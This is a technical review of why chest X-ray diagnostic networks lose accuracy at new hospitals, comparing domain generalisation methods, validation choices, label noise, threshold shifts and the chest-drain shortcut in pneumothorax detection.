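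Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible one at every hospital. The usual approximation multiplies the network's output by a dummy number w, which stays at 1, and minimises

Σ_d [ R_d + λ (∂R_d/∂w)² ]

If making the outputs larger or smaller would lower the loss at some hospital, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty grows.

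Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises differences in loss between hospitals:

Σ_d R_d + β · Var(R_1, …, R_K)

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares embeddings instead of losses. For two hospitals with average embeddings μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, it minimises

R_1 + R_2 + λ ( ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖² )

These objectives may not stop a network from using the hospital to predict disease. A network can identify the hospital almost perfectly from an X-ray, so a single classifier can give the best possible prediction at every training hospital by adding that hospital's prevalence term to the evidence from the lungs. This classifier minimises the worst hospital's loss as well as the average loss, so it is also the ideal solution for group DRO. It satisfies IRM's condition too, because rescaling it would not improve it at any hospital. A classifier that ignored the hospital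 would normally violate that condition, because its probabilities would be too low where the disease is common and too high where it is rare.

When each group is a whole hospital, group DRO leaves each hospital's prevalence unchanged, as domain-balanced sampling does. It would act differently if each group were a combination of hospital and label, which is closer to how Idrissi and colleagues used it.

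VREx and CORAL discourage use of the shortcut, but they also discourage sound diagnosis when prevalence differs between hospitals. A network that predicts the local effusion rate for every image has a loss of 0.67 at CheXpert and 0.23 at PadChest. VREx penalises this difference, which the network can reduce by getting worse at PadChest. CORAL makes the hospitals' average embeddings more similar. Because more of CheXpert's patients have an effusion, this can erase part of the disease signal, as LEACE did in the Dunedin images. Balancing prevalence first would prevent both problems, and NuRD takes a similar approach by combining a penalty with weights.

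These arguments concern ideal classifiers. Networks trained on limited data may behave differently, so the methods need testing.

### Eight methods tested on PadChest

The most thorough comparison on chest X-rays is *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. Its researchers trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested them on PadChest. They compared ERM and the four methods above with three others:

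- Risk variance penalisation (RVP) resembles VREx but penalises the standard deviation of the losses instead of their variance.
- Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) looks for features that, once known, leave the hospital with nothing to add about the label.
- Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) treats some training domains as if they were new and adjusts the network to do well on them.

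For each method, the researchers tried ten random combinations of settings and kept the best network. They repeated this search five times. They chose the best network in two separate ways, by its AUC on held-out images from the two training hospitals and by its AUC on the NIH images, which they used only for this purpose.

The table gives the average AUC on PadChest for networks that predicted eight labels together and for networks that predicted only pneumonia.

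| Method | Eight labels, chosen on training hospitals | Eight labels, chosen on NIH | Pneumonia, chosen on training hospitals | Pneumonia, chosen on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| VREx | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| RVP | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| IGA | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
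| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.600 | 0.578 |

No method beat ERM in all four columns. Group DRO and CORAL came closest, losing to ERM only on eight labels when the network was chosen using the training hospitals' data. CORAL did best on pneumonia, where its AUC was 0.038 higher than ERM's under either rule for choosing the network. But ERM's pneumonia AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the five repetitions, and CORAL's lead is less than twice its standard error. IGA and MLDG did clearly worse than ERM in all four columns.

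Two "oracle" networks show how much room there was for improvement. ERM trained on PadChest's own images reached 0.894 on eight labels and 0.841 on pneumonia. ERM's scores were therefore about 0.03 and 0.12 lower when it was moved to a new hospital, and CORAL recovered at most a third of the pneumonia loss. The second oracle, trained on all four datasets, scored slightly higher than the PadChest network on eight labels (0.900) but lower on pneumonia (0.812), another sign that other hospitals' pneumonia labels can do harm. The researchers point out that a hospital with enough labelled images could train on its own, which beat the domain generalisation methods in almost every case.

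They offer several possible reasons why the methods had so little effect. One is that two training hospitals may be too few to reveal which features are stable, because anything that happens to be the same at both will look stable. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are both American and consist of JPEG files, so a feature that depends on JPEG compression could look stable in training and fail on PadChest's PNG files.

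### A direct look at shortcut reliance

The same study also tested reliance on a shortcut, in this case the patient's sex rather than the hospital. The researchers discarded images until pneumonia affected 20% of men and 2% of women in MIMIC-CXR, and 10% and 3% in CheXpert. In PadChest, they made it equally common in both sexes.

They then measured the correlation between a patient's sex and the network's decision on PadChest, where 0 means no relation. When networks were selected using the training hospitals' data, the correlation was 0.25 for ERM and between 0.23 and 0.26 for group DRO, IRM, VREx and CORAL, compared with 0.03 for a network trained on PadChest. The more complex methods therefore removed almost none of the correlation. Their AUCs ranged from 0.605 to 0.653, close to ERM's 0.640 and far below the PadChest network's 0.840.

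However, the hospital labels these methods used didn't directly identify the shortcut. Sex predicted pneumonia in the same direction at both training hospitals, but more strongly at one. A network would have had to learn from that difference that sex was unreliable.

### The same result on photographs

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. For the first version of DomainBed, they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on its seven image datasets, none of them medical. They also compared three ways of choosing settings: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by leaving out each training domain in turn, and by accuracy on images from the test domain. They did not consider the third a fair benchmark, because it uses data a developer would not have. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the test domains.

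| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving domains out | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

None of the nine methods beat ERM by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, varied image distortions during training and careful tuning, which earlier comparisons often lacked. They leave open whether another method might outperform ERM with better tuning.

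The first version of DomainBed did not include VREx, but later results did. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VREx scored 84.9%, ERM 85.5% and CORAL 86.2%, according to *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026).

Researchers still treat ERM as the baseline that new methods must outperform. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its effectiveness a persistent puzzle, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) takes the DomainBed result as the starting point for a new benchmark. Other methods have sometimes done better in medicine. For example, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx clearly improved on ERM on an eye-disease benchmark.

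### How the validation hospital can create or erase a gain

Training produces many candidate networks, with different settings and stopping points. The rule for choosing among them can matter more than the training method.

In the PadChest comparison on eight labels, group DRO's AUC was 0.006 lower than ERM's (0.856 against 0.862) when the networks were selected on the training hospitals' data, but 0.015 higher (0.860 against 0.845) when they were selected on NIH data. Most of that reversal came from the fall in ERM's AUC. A paper that reported only the results from selection on NIH data could present group DRO as an improvement, although ERM selected on the training hospitals' data had the highest AUC of all.

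The sex experiment shows a larger reversal. VREx and ERM tied at 0.640 when the researchers selected networks using data from the training hospitals, but VREx led by 0.682 to 0.624 when they used NIH data. They had given the NIH images a weaker link between sex and pneumonia (7% of men, 4% of women), so that its strength fell between those in the training hospitals' data and PadChest. Selection on NIH data improved VREx's accuracy at the new hospital but hardly changed its reliance on the shortcut, as its decisions still had a correlation of 0.23 with sex.

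In an experiment in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, which used intensive-care records to predict death in hospital, the choice of validation data mattered far more than the training objective. The researchers added a false clue that matched the outcome for 80–100% of patients in the training regions, 10% in the test region and 50% in the validation region, where it was therefore useless. ERM had an AUC of 0.305 when the network was chosen using data from the training regions, and 0.678 when it was chosen using data from the validation region. The best of the other methods reached 0.400 when the training regions were used for this choice.

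Choosing settings on test data can distort the comparison further. In Colored MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, but this relationship is reversed in the hardest test domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When they used the training domains instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM's small lead in the last column of the DomainBed table comes entirely from this dataset. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

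A validation hospital helps most when it resembles the hospital that will use the classifier, particularly in whether the shortcut works there. If the shortcut works as well at the validation hospital as in training, the rule will tend to select networks that rely on it. Setting images aside for validation also leaves the developer with fewer to train on.

The same issue affects the experiment of Tetteh and colleagues, who used a third hospital to decide when to stop training. They used the same rule for random and domain-balanced sampling. The PadChest comparison of ERM and group DRO also treated both methods alike, yet changing the rule moved the difference between them by 0.021, about half the average gain Tetteh and colleagues reported. Repeating their comparison with the stopping point chosen on the training hospitals would show whether the gain depends on the rule. *Reliability-Aware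 Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) studies this kind of choice for ERM, group DRO, IRM, VREx and CORAL, using 51 saved versions of the network from each of 540 training runs.

The choice of test hospital also matters. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, every competing method scored higher on images from NIH, the external hospital, than on the internal PadChest images. The PadChest test set had only 305 images, 80% of them with scoliosis (a curved spine), and the NIH images were not a random sample either. The organisers warn against concluding that external images are easier or that generalisation across hospitals is solved.

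### More hospitals, without a special objective

Adding hospitals may help more than changing the objective. Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2019), in *A Strong Baseline for Domain Adaptation and Generalization in Medical Imaging*, used ten datasets to test this. They trained a DenseNet-121 to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, first on each of five datasets and then on all five together. The other five datasets, one from Indiana, one from Canada and three from China, served only for testing. Averaging their AUCs over these five gives the following:

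| Training data | Training images | Average AUC on five new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 200,874 | 0.737 |
| CheXpert | 152,938 | 0.739 |
| NIH | 89,322 | 0.757 |
| PadChest | 88,207 | 0.774 |
| Australian dataset | 100,000 | 0.783 |
| All five | 631,341 | 0.797 |

Pooling beat the average single dataset by 0.039, but the best one by only 0.014. Yao and colleagues' figures show that pooling scored clearly higher than the best single dataset on two of the Chinese collections (0.835 against 0.781 and 0.805 against 0.786), tied with it on the third, and scored slightly lower on the Indiana and Canadian images. These results contradict their statement that pooling gave the best result on every new dataset. Still, developers can't know beforehand which single dataset will transfer best, and with pooling they don't have to guess.

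The number of images alone doesn't explain these results, since the two largest single datasets transferred worst. But the pooled set was both larger and more varied than any of its parts, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the gain came from variety. A fairer test would keep the total size constant, for example by comparing 100,000 images from one hospital with 20,000 from each of five. Compton and colleagues did this with two hospitals and found that adding the second lowered worst-group accuracy in about half of the settings.

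The experiment also provides no evidence about sampling, because Yao and colleagues trained only one pooled network and don't state how they filled its batches. Domain-balanced sampling can change how much each hospital's images count, but it can't add variety that the collected images lack, such as a scanner or patient group that none of the training hospitals has.

### Foundation models trained on many datasets

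Ark+, one of the models that Cooke and colleagues tested with edited images, was trained on merged public datasets that include MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and VinDr-CXR. Ma, Pang and colleagues (*Ark+*, 2026) trained one version on 335,484 X-rays and another on 704,363. They report better results than earlier models, including one from Google trained on 821,544 mostly private X-rays.

The datasets use different label lists, which the developers did not try to merge. The method's first version, *Foundation Ark* (2023), cycles through the datasets during training. The datasets share one network, but each has its own output layer, which predicts that dataset's original labels.

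This design weakens the incentive that pooling creates to learn the hospital shortcut, even without balancing. Each output layer receives images from only one dataset, so it can store that dataset's prevalence as a constant. When all hospitals share an output layer, the network has to recognise the hospital to use its prevalence. The shared part of the network may still carry information about the hospital, since even networks trained on a single hospital do. Shortcuts within a dataset also remain, which fits Ark+'s responses to the edited images.

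*AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* (ASU News, 2025), published by the developers' university, describes Ark+ as resilient to uneven data and able to fight biases. Ma and colleagues' evaluations include an analysis of sex bias, but this doesn't measure how much the model relies on which hospital an image came from. They also used labelled images to adapt the model to many of its test tasks, which is easier than working at a new hospital with no labels.

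As training sets grow, fewer public datasets remain for external tests. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* notes that the competing foundation models it compares were trained on largely the same datasets. Some foundation models, such as *RadJEPA* (2026), learn from images without labels, and RadJEPA used about 840,000 images from five datasets. Such training cannot link a hospital to a disease, but a classifier later fitted to the embeddings can. The *RadJEPA* paper says that chest X-ray benchmarks are small, which makes performance estimates noisy.

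### Two recent methods with higher external AUCs

Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, report a clear advantage over ERM on chest X-rays. They used NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, leaving out each dataset in turn. Their method's average AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.801 for ERM. They did not compare it with group DRO, IRM, VREx or CORAL.

The method divides patients into groups by age and sex. A second network, the critic, uses each patient's hospital and group to find patterns in the classifier's errors, y − p. The classifier then learns to remove those patterns, so that its average error within each group is the same at every hospital.

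That condition does not rule out the hospital shortcut. A classifier that has learned each hospital's prevalence meets it, because its errors average zero at every hospital. A classifier that does not use hospital identity will predict too little disease where it is common and too much where it is rare, so it fails the condition unless prevalence within each age and sex group is the same at every hospital. Bai and colleagues assume that hospital assignment is effectively random within these groups. But effusion labels are more than three times as common in CheXpert as in the NIH images, and age and sex probably don't account for all of that difference.

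Their control experiment also casts doubt on the explanation. A version with a random variable in place of the hospital still reached 0.825, so more than half of the gain over ERM did not depend on knowing the hospital. The classifier also used embeddings from MedCLIP, whose earlier training included MIMIC-CXR reports, according to Kim and colleagues, so MIMIC-CXR was not entirely new to the classifier even when it was left out of training.

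In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) tried a much simpler method for developers with very few images. They trained a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias on 509 X-rays, with both classes from the same Spanish region, and added random noise to the images during training. Such noise can mask the fine texture that helps identify a hospital. They tested the classifier on 849 images from four other sources and averaged the results over 31 training runs.

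The external AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.879, while the internal AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.858. The gap between them shrank partly because the internal AUC fell, so the reduction overstates the benefit. It did so even more when the training set consisted of COVID-19 images from Spain and pneumonia images from NIH. The gap then fell from 0.233 to 0.077, but two thirds of that change came from a lower internal AUC, and the external AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.713.

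Adding noise improved the external AUC in all four combinations of sources that Mai and Hall tried, but did not make the classifiers reliable. With German COVID-19 images and PadChest pneumonia images, the network recognised 27% of COVID-19 cases from new sources without noise and only 19% with it. In all these training sets, each class still came from a separate collection, so the source predicted the diagnosis.

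### Fixes for demographic shortcuts at a new hospital

Even when a method reduces reliance on a shortcut at the training hospital, the benefit may not carry over to another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this for shortcuts based on age, race and sex. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using ERM and five alternatives, including resampling, group DRO and DANN. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the embedding, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail.

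The fairness measure was the gap in error rates between groups. For example, the rates at which ERM networks missed cardiomegaly differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and patients over 80. At the training hospital, group DRO and DANN could close this gap with little loss of AUC, and resampling narrowed the gaps in some cases.

The researchers then tested the networks on images from five other datasets. Networks with a higher AUC at the training hospital tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, five had a negative correlation between fairness at the training hospital and fairness elsewhere, and three had only a weak positive correlation. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, and −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

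Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a network when only data from the training hospital are available. Among networks with a good AUC, those whose embeddings contained the least information about the patient's group were fairer at new hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest fairness gap in training. DANN, which removes such information directly, had the best average fairness of the six methods. The P values for these comparisons, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far too small to come from the 42 test settings. They probably reflect the analysis's 1,000 random resamples, so the ranking is less certain than such small values would normally indicate.

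Fairness fails to transfer partly because a change of hospital can affect some patients more than others. A network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays without any finding wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. Treating the two groups equally in the training data could not have prevented this, because the gap appeared only at the new hospital.

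## Changes between hospitals that sampling cannot correct

A classifier that ignores hospital identity can still fail at a new hospital. A diagnostic label may mean something different there, and a threshold chosen at the training hospital may be much too high or too low. The classifier may also rely on a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Sampling only changes how often each image is used in training, so it does not fix these problems.

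### Findings that transfer and findings that don't

Cohen and colleagues trained networks on each of the four public datasets and tested them on the others. How well the networks transferred depended heavily on the finding. They transferred best for cardiomegaly, edema and effusion, and reasonably well for atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema and hernia. Networks trained on other datasets detected pneumonia well everywhere except on the NIH images, while the network trained on NIH detected it poorly. Transfer was worst for infiltration. Cohen and colleagues call its results "inverted" between PadChest and NIH, which suggests that a network trained on one dataset tended to rank the other's images in the wrong order.

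They argue that concept shift, a change in what label the same image would receive, matters more than changes in the images. They would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much if only the images had changed. But image changes could also produce this uneven pattern, which weakens the argument. A change in contrast, for example, could hide a faint patch of pneumonia but leave the outline of an enlarged heart visible.

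Their second argument is based on agreement between networks. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Networks trained on the same dataset from different random starting points had a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86. Networks trained on different datasets often agreed much less, sometimes even when both had a high AUC. The choice of threshold can't explain this, because the researchers used the best threshold for every network on every test set.

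But two good networks can have low agreement even if they use the same definition of the disease. Suppose 5% of patients have a finding, and two networks each classify 77% of the sick and 77% of the healthy correctly, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85. If they make their mistakes independently, their kappa is only 0.07, because most of their positive results are false positives, and these are mostly in different patients. The low kappas therefore show that networks from different hospitals make different mistakes, which could be caused by differences in the labels or in the images.

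In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained one network on five datasets, with a separate output for every combination of dataset and finding. Each output is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 image features. They then added a penalty to make the weights for the same finding more similar across datasets. For mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening, the weights remained different despite the penalty, so the same features still led to different predictions depending on which dataset's label the network was predicting.

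### Different labels for the same image

The best evidence for concept shift comes from relabelled images, because the image stays the same. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) compared the original NIH labels with three sets of labels that experts made by looking at the X-rays. Agreement was moderate at best, and it ranged from none to slight for pneumonia, edema, consolidation, emphysema, fibrosis and pleural thickening.

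Edema and consolidation don't fit the argument of Cohen and colleagues well, because predictions of both transferred at least reasonably well between datasets in their experiments. A network can evidently sometimes rank patients usefully despite poor agreement on labels.

Balancing doesn't help when hospitals label the same finding differently. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 100 at each show the same kind of faint shadow. Radiologists at A label 80 of these shadows pneumonia, while those at B label only 20. No other X-rays get this label, so its prevalence is 8% at A and 2% at B.

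A network that ignores the hospital will give every shadow a 50% probability of pneumonia, which is wrong at both hospitals. Drawing equal numbers of images from each hospital changes nothing, because they already contribute equally. Weighting the images so that 5% are labelled pneumonia at each hospital changes the rate of that label among shadows to 71% at A and 39% at B. The average is still about 50%, and knowing the hospital still helps to predict the label of a shadow, although it no longer helps to predict the label across all images.

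Cohen and colleagues suggest naming the source of each prediction, such as "NIH pneumonia", and showing users the outputs of several networks. They advise against training further on images from the hospital that will use the software, because the network may learn the hospital's labelling habits instead of the disease. A hospital might reasonably want software that follows its own definition of pneumonia, but better agreement with local labels would not prove that diagnosis had improved.

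### Labelling software or radiologists

The source of the disagreement matters because labelling programs are easier to fix than radiologists' habits. Cohen and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between radiologists. They point out that when two labelling programs were applied to the MIMIC-CXR reports, at most 2.6% of the labels for any finding differed.

An audit by Rafferty and Rajan suggests that the software is the cause. Two radiologists examined 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 from each dataset for each of six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with the label. The table gives the share of images whose label each radiologist agreed with.

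| Label | MIMIC-CXR, first / second radiologist | CheXpert, first / second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% / 95% | 50% / 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% / 70% | 70% / 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% / 40% | 35% / 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% / 40% | 20% / 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% / 30% | 30% / 40% |

Rafferty and Rajan read the original report when at least one radiologist rejected a label. The report supported the radiologist's alternative in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert. For MIMIC-CXR they give 61 of 71, although their categories add up to 74. In one example, the software had labelled an image as pneumonia although, according to the report, nothing suggested it.

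This is compatible with the agreement between the two programs, since programs with similar rules can make the same mistakes. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other about whether to accept the label in about a fifth of the images.

The audit used only 20 images for each figure in the table. The lung cancer row also partly reflects Rafferty and Rajan's decision, on a radiologist's advice, to rename the datasets' "lung lesion" label as "lung cancer". Because they chose the images by label, the audit mostly measures how often a positive label is right and provides little information about how many patients with a disease the software missed.

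With errors this large, balancing label prevalence across hospitals does not ensure that disease prevalence is balanced. If 10% of images at each of two hospitals are labelled as showing pneumothorax, but 80% of those labels are correct at one and 40% at the other, correctly labelled pneumothorax cases make up 8% of the first hospital's images and 4% of the second's.

### Two very different estimates of transfer

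Of the 84 external AUCs that Rafferty and Rajan report for their seven types of network, 31 are below 0.55 and 15 are above 0.80. By contrast, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, reports good transfer for both of its networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.)

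Both studies trained networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford, so a direct comparison is possible:

| | Rafferty and Rajan | Chapagai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NIH training images | about 25,000 | 76,491 |
| Direction of the beam | back to front only | both directions |
| Labels of the Stanford test images | software | agreed by three or five radiologists |
| Findings averaged | 6 | 8 |
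| AUC on NIH | 0.869 to 0.921 | 0.844 and 0.857 |
| AUC on Stanford | 0.484 to 0.538 | 0.803 and 0.824 |

Pooling cannot explain the drop in performance in either study, because each network was trained on images from a single hospital. Rafferty and Rajan link the poor transfer to a DenseNet-161's ability to identify the source dataset of 90% of the CheXpert images and nearly all images from the other datasets, but this test does not show that a disease classifier uses the differences between datasets.

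The test labels explain part of the gap. If a share p of the positive labels is correct and the wrongly labelled patients score like other healthy patients, the measured AUC is

p · A + (1 − p) / 2

where A is the AUC with correct labels. The two radiologists accepted about half of the CheXpert labels. With p = 0.5, an AUC of 0.824 would shrink to 0.66, which is a large drop but still well above 0.5. And the seven networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on CheXpert scored between 0.742 and 0.848 on its own test images, so software labels there are far from unpredictable.

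The choice of images doesn't explain the gap either. Using only one beam direction should make transfer easier. Rafferty and Rajan also reduced the common classes with one-sided selection, which discards examples that are redundant or close to another class. They did this before splitting the data, so it also changed the test sets. Removing difficult images may have raised their internal AUCs, but it doesn't obviously explain external AUCs near 0.5.

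Training and preprocessing are more plausible causes. Chapagai and colleagues used three times as many NIH images. They also randomly changed the images' brightness and contrast by up to 15%, which may help a network cope with another hospital's processing. Rafferty and Rajan mention no such changes in describing their training. Chapagai and colleagues also converted every dataset to the same brightness range and corrected inverted greyscale in the Vietnamese files. If one of two datasets were inverted or scaled differently, a network trained on one could work well on that dataset but fail on every finding in the other.

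Rafferty and Rajan's experiment shows no direct evidence of such a fault, but their lowest figures are hard to accept as typical. An average AUC of 0.5 implies that a network trained on thousands of X-rays learned almost nothing useful for other hospitals' images, even about enlarged hearts and large effusions. Other studies with software labels found much better transfer. Ong Ly and colleagues, for instance, reported an AUC of 0.73 when training on MIMIC-CXR and testing on CheXpert, while Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks scored 0.498 to 0.582 on the same transfer. Repeating their runs with several random seeds and identical preprocessing would be a simple way to check these figures.

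A higher AUC at an external hospital can also reflect an easier or better-labelled test. At two hospitals in Hanoi, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 had an average AUC of 0.893 over ten findings, compared with 0.829 at NIH for the same findings. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on each Vietnamese label. By the formula above, wrong labels on 16% of the NIH positives would account for the whole rise if the network worked equally well in both places. The Hanoi images were also all taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images were not.

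### Thresholds at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues chose a threshold for each finding on NIH images and left it unchanged elsewhere. The DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one patient out of 121. Its AUC for edema at Stanford was 0.83. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a suitable threshold would catch about 75% of the cases there while clearing about 75% of the other patients.

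A change in prevalence alone could not have caused the network to detect a smaller share of edema cases at Stanford. Edema was much more common in the Stanford test images (17%) than in the NIH ones (2%). But if edema looked the same at both hospitals and the label meant the same thing, patients with edema would have had similar scores, and the network would still have detected about 42% of them. Patients with edema must have had lower scores at Stanford, either because the images looked different or because the radiologists there counted milder cases as edema.

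The probability that a score represents depends on prevalence. If a score is well calibrated at an edema prevalence of 2%, a score of 10% corresponds to a probability of about 50% when prevalence is 17%. Correcting the scores for prevalence would therefore help with edema, but it would not account for changes in the images or the labels.

Thresholds also failed in the other direction. The vision transformer detected 49.5% of atelectasis cases at NIH and 70.0% at Stanford. In Rafferty and Rajan's experiment, most networks flagged nearly everybody at a new hospital. A ResNet-50 trained on NIH flagged 99.9% of the positives in MIMIC-CXR and correctly cleared 0.1% of the negatives, according to their results table (the text reverses the two figures). A developer therefore can't prevent the problem by setting every threshold a little lower.

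Sampling cannot correct this shift, because its size depends on the new hospital and sampling uses only the training images. It may even add to the problem, because discarding healthy patients to equalise prevalence raises the predicted probabilities and leaves a threshold chosen before balancing too low.

Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds again on a local sample, which can take a lot of labelling when a finding is rare. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points requires about 60 patients with the finding. At NIH's rate of edema, a hospital would have to label more than 2,500 X-rays to find that many, unless it could search its records for likely cases.

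The advice to choose thresholds locally conflicts slightly with the warning by Cohen and colleagues against local training. A threshold is only one number per finding, so adjusting it can't train a network to recognise new patterns, but a hospital that chooses it using unreliable local labels will still tune the software to the errors in those labels.

### Saliency maps did not flag the errors

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reveal which predictions to distrust, which could help a hospital that has no labelled images. They examined 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so the test included many errors.

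For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the concentration is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Highlighting spread evenly across the image gives 1. They then tested whether correct flags had more concentrated maps than false alarms.

For the DenseNet-121, the concentration of the saliency map did not predict errors at NIH (AUC 0.484) or Stanford (0.487), and predicted them only weakly in Hanoi (0.618). A much simpler measure, the distance between the score and the threshold, did better at all three sites, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the saliency measure to an error detector fitted at NIH did not usefully improve it at any site, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.011. In Hanoi, the addition made the detector worse for the DenseNet-121. After accounting for the other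 measures, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but with fewer in Hanoi.

A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights the chest. The experiment tested only one property of the maps and had no human readers, so a radiologist might still notice something that this measure misses. But keeping only the half of the DenseNet-121's flags farthest from the threshold reduced false alarms in Hanoi from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced them only to 50%.

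### Chest drains in pneumothorax detection

The third problem is a shortcut that every hospital shares, and the usual example is the chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a public DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present, and found that 80% had one.

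The network's overall AUC of 0.87 did not show that it detected pneumothorax much better in patients with a chest drain (0.94) than in those without (0.77). (These figures are not quite consistent, because with 80% of cases on drains and the same healthy patients in each comparison, the overall AUC would be 0.91.) The gap is dangerous because the network does worse on untreated patients, whose pneumothorax can kill them, than on patients already receiving care.

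*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the result with drain labels from another source. The researchers trained a drain detector on MIMIC-CXR, using mentions of drains in its reports as labels, and applied it to the NIH images. The detector's success suggests that drains look much the same in Boston and Maryland.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, tested whether the shortcut carries over to another hospital. They trained networks only on Stanford images and tested them on images from both Stanford and NIH. Each test compared 300 pneumothorax images with 300 images that showed neither a pneumothorax nor a drain.

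| Pneumothorax images | AUC at Stanford | AUC at NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The networks' scores fell by 0.036 for patients with drains and by 0.112 for patients without when testing moved to the NIH data. An external test in which most patients had drains would therefore have made the networks look robust, even though they had become much worse at finding untreated cases.

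Larger pneumothoraces in patients with drains could explain some of the gap, but not the misleading pairs in Kina and Petersen's experiment, where the uncorrected network usually gave the higher score to the patient with a drain and no pneumothorax. The link between drains and pneumothorax in its training images was far from perfect, since 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. However, the drain labels were imperfect, because most came from a detector with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images.

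### CLIP-type models

Newer models learn from reports instead of fixed labels. CLIP, a method first developed for everyday photographs, trains one network on images and another on text so that matching images and texts get similar embeddings. A model trained this way on X-rays and their reports can detect a disease without further training by comparing an X-ray's embedding with those of "Chest pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and choosing the closer one.

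In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on NIH images. Five scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax patients had drains, on an adjusted precision-recall score where random ranking gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. According to the abstract, all six did better with drains, but the results section makes an exception of CXR-CLIP. Its AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was only 0.45, no better than chance, so its performance could hardly drop when drains were absent. Training on radiology reports may not remove the shortcut, because a radiologist who describes a treated pneumothorax will often mention the drain too.

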